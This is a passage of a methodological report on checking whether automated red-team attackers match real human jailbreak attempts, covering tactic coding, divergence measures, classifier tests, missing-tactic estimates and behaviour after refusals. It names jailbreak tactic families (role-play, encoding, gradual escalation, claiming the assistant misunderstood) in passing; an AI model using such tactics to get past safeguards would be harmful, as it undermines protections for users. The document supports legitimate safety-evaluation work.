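### Hiding the source and measuring agreement

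A coder who knows that a program wrote an attack may look harder for a clever technique in it. The tester should therefore shuffle real and synthetic attempts together, give them the same layout, and remove names, dates and anything else that reveals the source. Hiding the target model's final answer also helps, because a coder who sees that an attempt succeeded may search for a tactic to explain the success. Coders may still recognize the source from the writing style. If they can guess it much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the tester should be wary of small differences between the sets.

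At least two people should code the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree is misleading for rare tactics. Suppose two coders read 1,000 attempts, each marks 50 as encoding, and they overlap on only 25. They agree on 95% of the attempts, mostly because both left the label off. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.95, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both coders had assigned their labels at random, 0.905. Kappa is about 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The F1 score, which ignores cases where both coders left the label off, is 0.5:

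F1 = 2 · both / (2 · both + only A + only B)

Damianakis and Psounis used an F1 score to check a language model's labels against those of the first author, who coded 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the source of each record. The score was 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the narrower techniques. Agreement was strong, but the first author had helped to write the taxonomy, and a newcomer might apply it differently.

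These scores also pool all the labels, so common labels affect them most. Obfuscation appeared in only 252 of the 4,663 benchmark templates. A coder whose only mistake was missing half of those cases would lower the pooled score for the whole set by less than 0.01. A tester who cares about obfuscation needs a separate score for it. *Guarding the Guardrails* gives no figure in its main text for agreement among the people who labelled its conversations, so its family counts could depend partly on who did the coding.

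### Auditing the model that codes the rest

People can code a few hundred attempts, but a chat log may contain hundreds of thousands, so a language model usually codes the rest. Damianakis and Psounis required their model to choose labels from a fixed list and to quote the words behind each one. Over 99.5% of the quotations matched the record exactly. Requiring quotations guards against invented evidence, although a real quotation can still have the wrong label. When the model coded eight records at a time instead of one, its consistency with its own earlier labels fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96 for the broad classes.

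The results in *Guarding the Guardrails* were much worse. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, found only 22% of the families that people had assigned to 91 successful conversations, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. The task was harder than ordinary coding because GPT-5 had to name the techniques likely to make the target comply in its next reply, from conversations that were mostly in Italian and often ran over several turns. Differences between the models alone cannot explain the gap between 26% and 97%, and a good score on one kind of record may not carry over to another.

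The audit has to cover real and synthetic attempts separately. Suppose role-play makes up 30% of each set, and the model correctly labels 90% of the tidy synthetic cases but only 60% of the messier human ones. Suppose it also wrongly labels 2% of the other attempts in each set as role-play. It will then label 28.4% of synthetic attempts and 19.4% of real ones as role-play, a nine-point difference even though the true rates are equal.

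A judge's errors distort a success rate in the same way. If the tester has estimated the coding model's error rates from a human-coded sample, rearranging the formula for judges recovers the true share:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here m is the share of attempts that the model labels positive, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. For the real attempts, (0.194 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) gives 30% again. The correction becomes unreliable when TPR is close to FPR, because small errors in either estimate then change the result a lot.

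### Making room for new tactics

When no label fits, coders tend to pick the nearest one, so they record a new tactic as an old one. An "other" label prevents this if coders also have to describe the tactic. It must be separate from "no tactic" and "unclear", because a new tactic, a plain request and an unreadable message mean very different things for coverage.

Maple and colleagues do not allow a catch-all category. When an attack fits no existing category, they describe what is new about it, look for similar cases, and test whether a new branch would improve the taxonomy. This is a sensible way to maintain a benchmark, but someone measuring frequencies needs a temporary category in which to count the attempt.

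PIAtlas can hide an unfamiliar tactic among plain commands, because any injection that passes none of the other tests counts as instruction manipulation. Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class. This is good evidence that the six classes are broad, but a default class also makes it easier for everything to fit. They would add a class only after its mechanism had appeared in at least three independent public sources, among other conditions, but a company that sees a new tactic in its own traffic should not wait that long.

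Open clustering is a check that does not depend on the codebook. A program converts the text of each attempt into a list of numbers, then groups attempts with similar numbers, without using any labels. Damianakis and Psounis tried this on attack templates. They instructed the program to represent how a prompt was built rather than the request it contained, and agreement between its clusters and their labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without that instruction, agreement was clearly lower. Clustering can therefore suggest new categories but can't replace human coders, especially since a cluster may reflect a shared topic or language instead of a tactic.

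The tester should cluster real and synthetic attempts together, including those already labeled, because coders may have forced a new tactic into an old category. A cluster with only real attempts deserves a close look, since it may reflect a tactic that the attacker model never produces. If people who read a sample from the cluster agree that the tactic is new, the tester adds it to the codebook and recodes both sets. Recoding only the real set would leave any synthetic examples under their old label and make the attacker's coverage look worse than it is.

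## Measuring how far the synthetic set is from the real one

Once coders have labelled both sets, testers can describe each one as a list of tactics and their shares. A divergence measures how far apart the two lists are. Testers can choose among several divergences, which react to different faults. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways generated data can fail to match real data. The generator can produce things that rarely or never occur in reality, and it can fail to produce things that do, which in an automated adversary means poor coverage.

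The invented example below has both faults. Each attempt has one label.

| Tactic | Real attempts | Synthetic attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Role-play | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Gradual escalation | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Encoding | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Other | 5% | 0% | 5 points |

### Comparing two lists of shares

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

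TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

Here p(t) is the share of real attempts that use tactic t, and q(t) is the share of synthetic attempts that do. The differences in the table add up to 90 percentage points. The formula halves this because the sum counts each mismatch twice, once as a surplus in one row and once as a shortage in another, so the distance is 0.45. This means 45% of the synthetic attempts would have to switch tactics for the shares to match.

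Total variation increases with both faults but doesn't distinguish them. In the example, the five points of missing "other" tactics count the same as the five points of extra role-play, although reweighting can correct only the role-play.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences. From real to synthetic, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

Direct requests are eight times as common in the real set, so they add 0.40 · ln 8, or about 0.83. "Other" tactics make up 5% of the real set and none of the synthetic set. As a synthetic share shrinks towards zero, the ratio of real to synthetic share grows without limit, so the "other" row makes the whole divergence infinite. Someone who expected attempts to follow the synthetic shares would consider "other" tactics impossible, so seeing one would be infinitely surprising.

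An infinite result is a useful sign that the synthetic set lacks a real tactic, but the result is infinite even if that tactic makes up only 0.01% of real attempts, or if the attacker occasionally produces it and the sample happened to miss it. Testers therefore usually smooth the counts by adding a small constant to each before calculating the shares. Pillutla and colleagues suggest ½ as a rule of thumb. For a synthetic set of 1,000 attempts, adding ½ to each of its five counts lowers the divergence to 0.96.

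This number depends heavily on the smoothing. A constant of 0.01 would give 1.16, and a constant of ½ in a set of 100,000 attempts with the same shares would give 1.20. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothing can make estimates from limited samples more accurate, but it cannot reveal whether an attacker never uses a tactic or just hasn't used it yet. A tester who reports a smoothed divergence should also report the constant, the sample size and the tactics with a count of zero.

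The KL divergence from synthetic to real swaps the two lists:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ q(t) · ln(q(t) / p(t))

In the example, it is 0.90, almost entirely because of encoding, which is nine times as common in the synthetic set. The "other" row adds nothing because its synthetic share is zero. So this direction detects tactics the attacker invents or overuses, while the direction from real to synthetic detects those it misses or underuses.

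The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each list with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The JS divergence is always finite, because every tactic in either list has a share above zero in the average. With natural logarithms it ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and it is 0.19 in the example. Both faults raise it, but the missing "other" row contributes only about 0.02 of the 0.19, so the JS divergence can be low even when a rare tactic is absent.

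| Measure | Value in the example | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.45 | Real tactics missed or unreal ones invented |
| KL, real to synthetic | Infinite, or 0.96 after smoothing | Real tactics missed |
| KL, synthetic to real | 0.90 | Unreal tactics invented or rare ones overused |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.19 | Either fault, with little weight on rare tactics |

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

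These measures can only detect differences that the codebook records. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict whether an attempt is real or synthetic. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester pools equal numbers of real and synthetic attempts, labels each with its source, shuffles them and sets some aside. The tester then trains the classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on those set aside. If both sets came from the same distribution, no classifier could do better than 50% except by luck.

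With equal numbers from each source, a classifier's best possible accuracy is ½ · (1 + TV), where TV is the total variation between the two sets. In the example, a classifier that saw only the tactic labels could reach 72.5% by guessing "synthetic" for role-play and encoding and "real" for everything else.

A classifier given the full text may be much better at telling the sets apart for reasons unrelated to tactics. The attacker model might spell perfectly, or open every conversation with the same greeting. An accuracy of 99% would then show a difference in style, even if the tactics were identical. To test for a difference in tactics, the tester can give the classifier only the tactic labels, or text with the payload and obvious stylistic clues removed.

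The tester also can't tell from accuracy which fault is responsible. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the classifier's most confident predictions. Among those that are correct, the real attempts may use a tactic that the attacker misses, and the synthetic ones may use a tactic that people don't. The tester should keep all attempts by one person, and all copies of one template, on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognizing near-copies of attempts it was trained on.

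The test works poorly on small sets. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test can't use the whole sample to compute accuracy, since some of the data must go to training. If the tester sets aside 100 attempts to measure accuracy, the classifier needs to get about 58% of them right for a significant result at the 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% will do that only about a quarter of the time. An accuracy near 50% on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic and real sets match.

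### How 24 simulators compared with real users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 24 language models could imitate chatbot users. The users were ordinary people who wanted help with code or writing, so the results do not show how large the gap is for automated attackers, but a tester could use the same method on attacks.

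Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in English from WildChat, and a language model summarized what each user wanted. Each simulator then pursued these goals in new conversations with a fixed assistant, so every real conversation had a simulated counterpart.

A language model then described six facets of the user's behaviour in each conversation. Four cover the user's requests, responses to the assistant, background information and communication style. The other two use standard schemes to label what each message does, such as informing or requesting. The model had instructions to leave out the topic, so that a description would refer to "executing a task" rather than coding.

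Mehri and colleagues then clustered the embeddings (numerical versions) of the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups. They calculated what share of the real conversations fell into each group, did the same for the simulated conversations, and compared the two distributions using the KL and JS divergences.

They also measured a real-to-real baseline, the divergence between two samples of real users. For each conversation in the real set, they found a different user's conversation with a similar goal, then compared these matches with the original set. The JS divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. A perfect simulator should match these figures but not beat them.

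No simulator came close to the baseline. On coding, the best three were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a much smaller model trained specifically to imitate people. They scored between 0.246 and 0.248, about nine times the baseline. The gap was larger on writing, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.466. UserLM-8b, another small model trained as a simulator, did better at 0.411, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test data.

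Chance probably accounts for most of the baseline. If two samples come from the same population, their expected JS divergence is roughly (k − 1) / 4n, where k is the number of groups and n is the number of conversations in each sample. With 500 groups and 5,000 conversations, this is 0.025. By this measure, then, the real users in the two samples behaved almost identically.

The same calculation shows why a tester can't reuse the figure of 0.028 in another study. With 500 attempts in each set and 500 groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a divergence of nearly 0.3, which is more than the best simulators' scores on coding. With the same number of attempts and five hand-coded tactics, chance would produce only 0.002. A tester with a small reference set therefore needs broad categories, or chance variation will hide the real difference between the two sets.

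The baseline can also be high for reasons other than chance. On one of the two message-labelling schemes, the two samples of real coding users differed by 0.32. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 on the same scheme, which is only about twice the baseline. Without the baseline, a tester would have blamed the simulator for the whole difference.

The study's KL figures are harder to interpret because they don't fit its JS figures. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the two KL divergences are 0.261 and 0.265. By the definitions above, the JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of their sum, or about 0.13, but the reported figure is 0.248. Heavier smoothing of the KL figures would explain this. The JS figures are safer to compare.

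### What the comparison captures

To check the groups, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. They chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the groups reflect similarities people can recognize. It doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, because the participants didn't see the conversations behind them. A tester who adapts the method to attacks should also have people compare some descriptions with the original conversations.

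Using descriptions made a big difference to the results. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw coding conversations instead, GPT-5.4's divergence from real users fell from 0.248 to 0.054. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, fell from 0.427 to 0.042, going from much worse than GPT-5.4 to slightly better. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low scores to overlap in words and subject matter, which makes sense because the simulators were pursuing the real users' goals, so each simulated conversation was about the same thing as a real one. Using raw text hid a smaller share of the gap on writing, where GPT-5.4 still scored 0.282, compared with 0.479 using descriptions.

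An automated attacker that receives payloads from real attempts would probably also seem more realistic than it is. Its conversations would be about the same forbidden subjects as the real ones, so it could score well on a comparison of the raw text even if it used completely different tactics.

Clustering also hides some differences. Mehri and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate real from simulated descriptions using the embeddings before clustering, and accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%. For GPT-5.4 on coding, it was 94.7%. That accuracy implies a JS divergence of at least 0.48 between the unclustered embeddings, about twice the figure for the 500 groups. Real and simulated users in the same group evidently still differed in ways a classifier could learn. Whether those differences matter depends on what they are. For a test of safeguards, a difference in how often users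 thank the assistant matters less than a difference in how often they give up after one refusal.

Mehri and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a simulator of users on coding tasks, looking at which words were typical of groups that came mostly from real users or mostly from the simulator. The simulator missed users who were terse, businesslike or commanding. It invented excessively friendly users, with many greetings, thanks and farewells. It did better at imitating people who rejected a proposed solution or asked for an alternative.

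Many simulators resembled one another, and 30% of pairwise comparisons between them gave a JS divergence below 0.10. Agreement between two automated attackers is therefore poor evidence that either is realistic, because both may be unrealistic in the same ways. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from the real set on coding, but only to 0.226.

Part of the measured gap may come from the use of different assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the answers they receive. The baseline doesn't account for this, because both of its samples came from conversations with ChatGPT. Even a perfect simulator might therefore have scored above 0.028. A comparison of real and simulated attackers should use the same target model and safeguards for both where possible, since people respond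 differently to a refusal than to an answer.

Mehri and colleagues also acknowledge that a gap can be desirable, for example when a developer wants to stress-test an assistant with rare or hostile behaviour.

### Rare tactics and tactics nobody has seen

A comparison can only include tactics that appear in the samples. If a tactic makes up 1% of real attempts, the chance that none of n independently sampled real attempts uses it is 0.99ⁿ, so a tester needs 299 attempts for at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. For a tactic that makes up 0.1% of real attempts, the tester needs 2,995.

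These numbers apply to one tactic at a time. If ten different tactics each make up 1% of attempts, a sample of 299 has only about a 60% chance of including all ten, and the tester would need about 525 attempts for a 95% chance. Measuring a tactic's share takes a much larger sample than seeing it once. A sample of 299 will contain about three examples of a 1% tactic, far too few to tell whether its true share is 0.5% or 2%.

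The reference set will usually lack some tactics, and the missing mass is the share of real attempts that use them. It sounds impossible to measure, but the number of tactics that appear exactly once gives a good clue. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of tactics seen exactly once and n is the number of attempts. If 20 tactics appear once each in 500 attempts, the estimate is 20/500, or 4%. About one in 25 further attempts from the same source should use a tactic that isn't in the reference set.

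This works because we can treat one of the 500 attempts, picked at random, as if it were the next to arrive. Its tactic is missing from the other 499 only if it is one of the 20 attempts whose tactic appears once, and the chance of that is 4%.

The estimate is rough for a sample of this size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the same idea to study false statements by language models, cites a bound that holds for any distribution. For 500 attempts, the bound allows the true missing mass to be nearly eight percentage points above its expected value in one sample out of 20. The missing mass varies much less for most distributions, but the tester should treat 4% only as an indication.

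The result also depends on how finely the codebook divides tactics. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to criteria for judging text and notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates it. If coders treated every new wording of a role-play as a new tactic, most tactics would appear once and the estimated missing mass would be very large. With only the five categories in the example, none would appear exactly once in a large sample, so the estimate would be zero even if the sample missed some tactics, because the "other" row absorbs anything new. The tester should first split that row into the specific tactics that coders described.

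Good–Turing assumes that attempts are independent, but people often repeat their own tactics. If someone invents a tactic and uses it 30 times, it no longer counts as a singleton even though only one person in the sample has thought of it, so the estimate will be too low. A better approach is to divide the number of tactics that only one person used by the number of distinct person–tactic pairs. This estimates how often a person's use of a tactic would be new to the reference set, which differs slightly from the share of attempts that would be new.

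Even a good estimate applies only to the source the sample came from. If careful misusers avoid public chat sites, we cannot use WildChat to estimate how many of their tactics are missing.

Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next input from an automated testing program will reveal something new. A developer could apply it to an automated attacker, but the result would describe only what that attacker is likely to produce if it continues. An attacker that uses only two tactics will soon have an estimated missing mass of zero, even if real people use 20. And if the attacker learns from its successes, its attempts aren't independent, so the estimate may be wrong even for its own future output.

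### Confidence intervals when people make many attempts

Suppose a reference set has 2,000 attempts, of which 35% use role-play. If the attempts were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be 35% plus or minus about 2 percentage points. But if 100 people made 20 attempts each, and most stuck to a favourite tactic, the set contains much less information than its size suggests.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction for this, called the design effect:

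DEFF = 1 + ρ · (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of attempts per person, and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. If ρ is 0.5 and m is 20, the design effect is 10.5. The 2,000 attempts give only as much information as about 190 independent ones, and the interval widens to plus or minus 7 points.

This formula works best when everyone makes a similar number of attempts, which is rarely true of misuse. On the Crucible practice site, one person made over a sixth of all attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the actual similarities within each group instead of one average correlation. Miller studied test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. In this comparison, the groups are people for the real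 attempts and seed requests or attacker runs for the synthetic ones.

Another option is a mixed-effects model, which treats the differences between groups as random variation of a single size. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is only an approximation when some groups are much more repetitive than others. Some people reuse one template while others try something new each time, so clustered standard errors are probably the better choice for attack records.

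Neither method gives a ready-made interval for a divergence. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated estimates, and a divergence is one of these. To bootstrap it, the tester draws people at random from the reference set, with replacement, and includes all of each person's attempts. The tester does the same with the groups in the synthetic set, recalculates the divergence, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the divergence depends on who happened to be in the sample.

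Resampling adds noise, which tends to increase a divergence, so the tester should resample the real-to-real baseline in the same way. The tester must also keep all of a person's attempts in the same half of the real data. If one person's attempts appear in both halves, the halves will look more alike than two groups of different people would, and the baseline will be too low to judge the attacker fairly.

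A red team of 12 people is a sample of 12, even if it produces 100,000 attempts. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, and here each person is a group. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

### Significant differences that don't matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In the classifier test, the range of accuracies that chance can explain shrinks as the number of held-back attempts grows. With a million independent attempts, an accuracy of 50.1% is significant, even though it is barely better than guessing. With that much data, two samples of real users from consecutive weeks would probably fail the test too.

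A significance test is used to detect any difference between two sets, and a synthetic set nearly always differs somehow from a real one. It is more useful to know whether the difference is large enough to affect the safety claim. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend reading the classifier's accuracy alongside the significance level, because the accuracy shows how distinguishable the sets are. For the same reason, a tester should report the size of a divergence, its interval and the baseline.

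Choosing a tolerance before looking at the results also helps. Suppose the tester allows the total variation to exceed the real-to-real baseline by up to 0.05. If the measured excess is 0.03, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.04, the difference is significant but acceptable. If the excess is also 0.03 but the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, the difference is not significant, but the tester needs more data to tell whether it is within the tolerance.

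The right tolerance depends on the claim, because total variation also limits how much the wrong mix of tactics can change a success rate. Missing tactics need a separate rule, because total variation can be small even when a missing tactic works nearly every time. If the synthetic set omits a tactic that makes up 1% of real attempts and is otherwise accurate, the total variation is only 0.01, well within the tolerance.

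## Checking how simulated attackers behave over a whole conversation

A set of simulated attacks can contain every tactic in the right proportion and still misrepresent what people do after a refusal. Some give up, while others rephrase the request, ask for something different, or come back with a new account. An automated attacker may keep trying until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit. A monitor that flags any account after five refusals would catch almost every attacker of that kind, but it would miss anyone who tries twice and leaves.

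### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how refusals affected users of 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. People who send risky requests often leave early whatever answer they get, so simply comparing refused and answered conversations can exaggerate the effect of refusing. Models' answers are partly random, so a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation instead. With Koala-13B, an open model from 2023, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The difference fell to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked.

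Thirteen combinations of model and traffic had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Many users leave even without a refusal. With one 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, only 36% to 41% of users sent a second message after the model answered their first.

Kireyev also had a language model classify 3,046 messages that people sent after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats. After an answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. This is good evidence that refusals change what people do next, but the percentages aren't rates for misusers, because the sample includes requests that a moderation tool scored very low, such as an exam question about a facial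 nerve.

Users of one GPT-3.5 version from 2023 were unusually persistent. After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. An empty message makes the model answer again, so it works as a retry. A tester who deleted blank messages while cleaning the log would remove a large share of these users' retries.

Some user reactions don't appear in a conversation's log. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, a 2026 study of refusals in mental-health conversations, one participant switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. In ChatGPT's logs, that person would seem to have given up.

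### Frequency match and response match

A simulator has a frequency match if it does something as often as people do. It has a response match if its behaviour changes as much as theirs when the assistant behaves differently. Suppose people escalate after 20% of refusals and 6% of answers, and the assistant refuses half the time, so people escalate 13% of the time overall. A simulator that escalates 13% of the time whatever the assistant does has a frequency match but not a response match. If the developer then makes the assistant refuse every request, people will escalate 20% of the time, but the simulator will stay at 13%.

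Huang (2026), *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured both kinds of match on the same conversations. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which a user took a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. Simulators received each conversation through the assistant's reply and wrote the user's next message. Without being told which messages were real, a judge model then classified each real or simulated message by whether it pushed back, either by disputing the assistant's reply or by insisting on the user's position.

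| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The main comparison, between real users and Luna, covers 1,777 conversations in which both replied. The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

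Huang's measure of response match, the stance gap, subtracts the real difference from the simulated one. For Luna it is about −12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to −8. Opus pushed back far too often, but it did react to the assistant's stance. A constant excess of pushback cancels out in the subtraction, so a simulator can have a poor frequency match and a much better response match.

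The result for Luna depends partly on what counts as pushback. In 21% of its messages after a challenge, Luna said the assistant had misread the request, which is not pushback under Huang's codebook. An AI auditor read 40 of these messages and judged about half to be disguised insistence. Counting 30% to 50% of all such messages as pushback shrinks the gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them removes it. Testers of simulated attackers will face the same problem, because an attacker can repeat a refused request by claiming that the assistant misunderstood it.

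Luna reacted more strongly than real users to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model rated as wrong, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. It often argued against the claim it was supposed to hold. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make its response to the assistant's stance more like theirs.

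A refusal is one way of challenging a user, so the method suits simulated attackers well. The numbers probably don't apply to them, because these users were defending a position, while someone seeking forbidden help may not care whether the refusal is justified. The simulators also differed greatly from one another, which is a reason to test each attacker model separately.

### Simulated customers and security decisions

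*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools to help airline and shop customers. On 165 tasks, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

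The simulators were mostly easier to deal with than real people. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of those by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o was polite more than three times as often as people were. Simulators also tended to give the agent more information at once. A simulated attacker that did this might reveal its whole purpose in the first message, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

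People also used more accusatory language than simulators did, while some simulators politely tried another approach. But Zhou and colleagues counted such language in all messages, not just those after an agent's mistake, so this is weak evidence about how simulators react to failure. The human participants were also playing customers whose goals the researchers had chosen, so the study is a better guide to simulating bounty participants, who receive set questions, than to simulating people who can drop or change their own goals.

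*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who had goals of their own. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Simulators received part of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In a typical case, the real customer replied "Busy" and the simulated customer asked about the price.

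Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This almost eliminated the average error, but the simulator still seemed too keen in conversations with eventual non-buyers and now seemed too reluctant in those with eventual buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to disengage but had not learned which of the people it was simulating should do so.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. Suppose two conversations are identical up to a point. One customer then says "busy" and never buys, while the other asks about the price and later pays. A perfect simulator has only the conversation so far to go on, so it would give each reply half the time in both cases. The simulated customer would therefore look too keen in the first conversation and too reluctant in the second. For the same reason, a tester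 should not sort real attackers by whether they eventually succeeded and then expect a simulator to match each group.

The more reliable finding is that, without special instructions, simulated customers resisted less than real ones in both groups. The experiment doesn't fully support the title's claim about walking away, because it compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied. It therefore didn't measure how often customers left without replying, and simulated attackers may be even worse at imitating those departures.

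In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models simulate people's security behaviour. They turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests and gave them to 12 models, which averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Larger and newer models did not reliably score higher. Eleven of the tests directly measured whether simulated people responded as real people had, for example by disclosing more on a casual website than on a formal one.

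On these behavioural tests, a score of 50 means the simulated people behaved the same in both conditions. The median score was 51.5, which corresponds to a change of only about 15% in the right direction. Larger changes also score higher even when they exceed the change in real people, so a high score would not prove a good match.

The simulated users' behavior depended heavily on how they were described. In one test, real people disclosed more when a website linked to its privacy policy. With one style of description, at least 99 of 100 simulated users gave false information whether or not the link was there. With another, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. A tester should therefore check the attacker with the exact instructions used in the safety test. The study provides little other evidence about attackers, because it covers ordinary users' single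 decisions and not repeated attempts to overcome a refusal.

### Authentic and synthetic cyberbullying

Cyberbullying is closer to misuse because the behaviour is hostile. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten authentic group chats with 120 synthetic ones generated by three models first released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3). The "authentic" chats were role-plays in which teenagers took parts such as bully, victim or supporter.

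The models reproduced the broad structure of the authentic chats. Each role wrote roughly the right share of the messages, and bullies issued more commands and accusations than victims did. But the models often got the intensity wrong. Profanity made up about 9% of bullies' words in the authentic chats and 38% in Grok-2's. GPT-4o used much less, and reviewers found no bullying in a third of the excerpts from its chats. Victims' supporters apologized or defended someone in 25% of their authentic messages, compared with 71% to 99% of their synthetic ones.

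Readers did not necessarily notice such errors. Reviewers rated Llama's chats 4.36 out of 5 for realism, almost the same as the authentic chats (4.38), even though the victims' supporters in Llama's chats were defensive in 81% of their messages.

Kazemi and colleagues also divided each chat into 20 stages and measured the average toxicity of each. Grok-2's pattern had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.0067 from the authentic one, but the two were negatively correlated (−0.33). Authentic toxicity varied only moderately between stages, so even a flat line would have had a low divergence from it. With only 20 points, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but the example shows why a tester should check the order of events as well as their overall distribution.

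This is evidence that one model may tone down a simulated attacker's hostile behaviour while another exaggerates it. It doesn't show how simulated attackers react to refusals, because each model wrote all the participants' messages and no assistant took part.

### The replay test

A tester can adapt Huang's and Chen's methods to attackers by taking real misuse attempts and cutting each conversation just after a refusal. The simulator receives everything up to that point and either writes the next message or ends the conversation. If it also needs a description of the user's goal, the tester should base this only on the earlier messages, since later ones would reveal what the person did next. Coders then use the same codebook to label the real and simulated moves without knowing which are which.

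Comparing moves after refusals tests for a frequency match. To test for a response match, the tester also needs similar conversations in which the assistant answered. This takes a lot of data. Even with almost 1,800 conversations, the stance gap in Huang's study had a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The margin of error should also account for several conversations coming from the same person.

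To measure what happens after the next move, the tester has to let the simulator continue with a live target model.

| Measure | What to compare | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | Shares who leave, repeat, rephrase, escalate, complain or change the subject | Full text, empty messages and a record of every refusal |
| Further tries | Number of later attempts at the same goal | Links between one person's conversations |
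| Time to quitting | Share who stop after the first refusal, the second, and so on | Times, account closures and usage limits |
| Change of goal | Share whose later requests serve a different purpose | Enough earlier conversation to identify the original goal |

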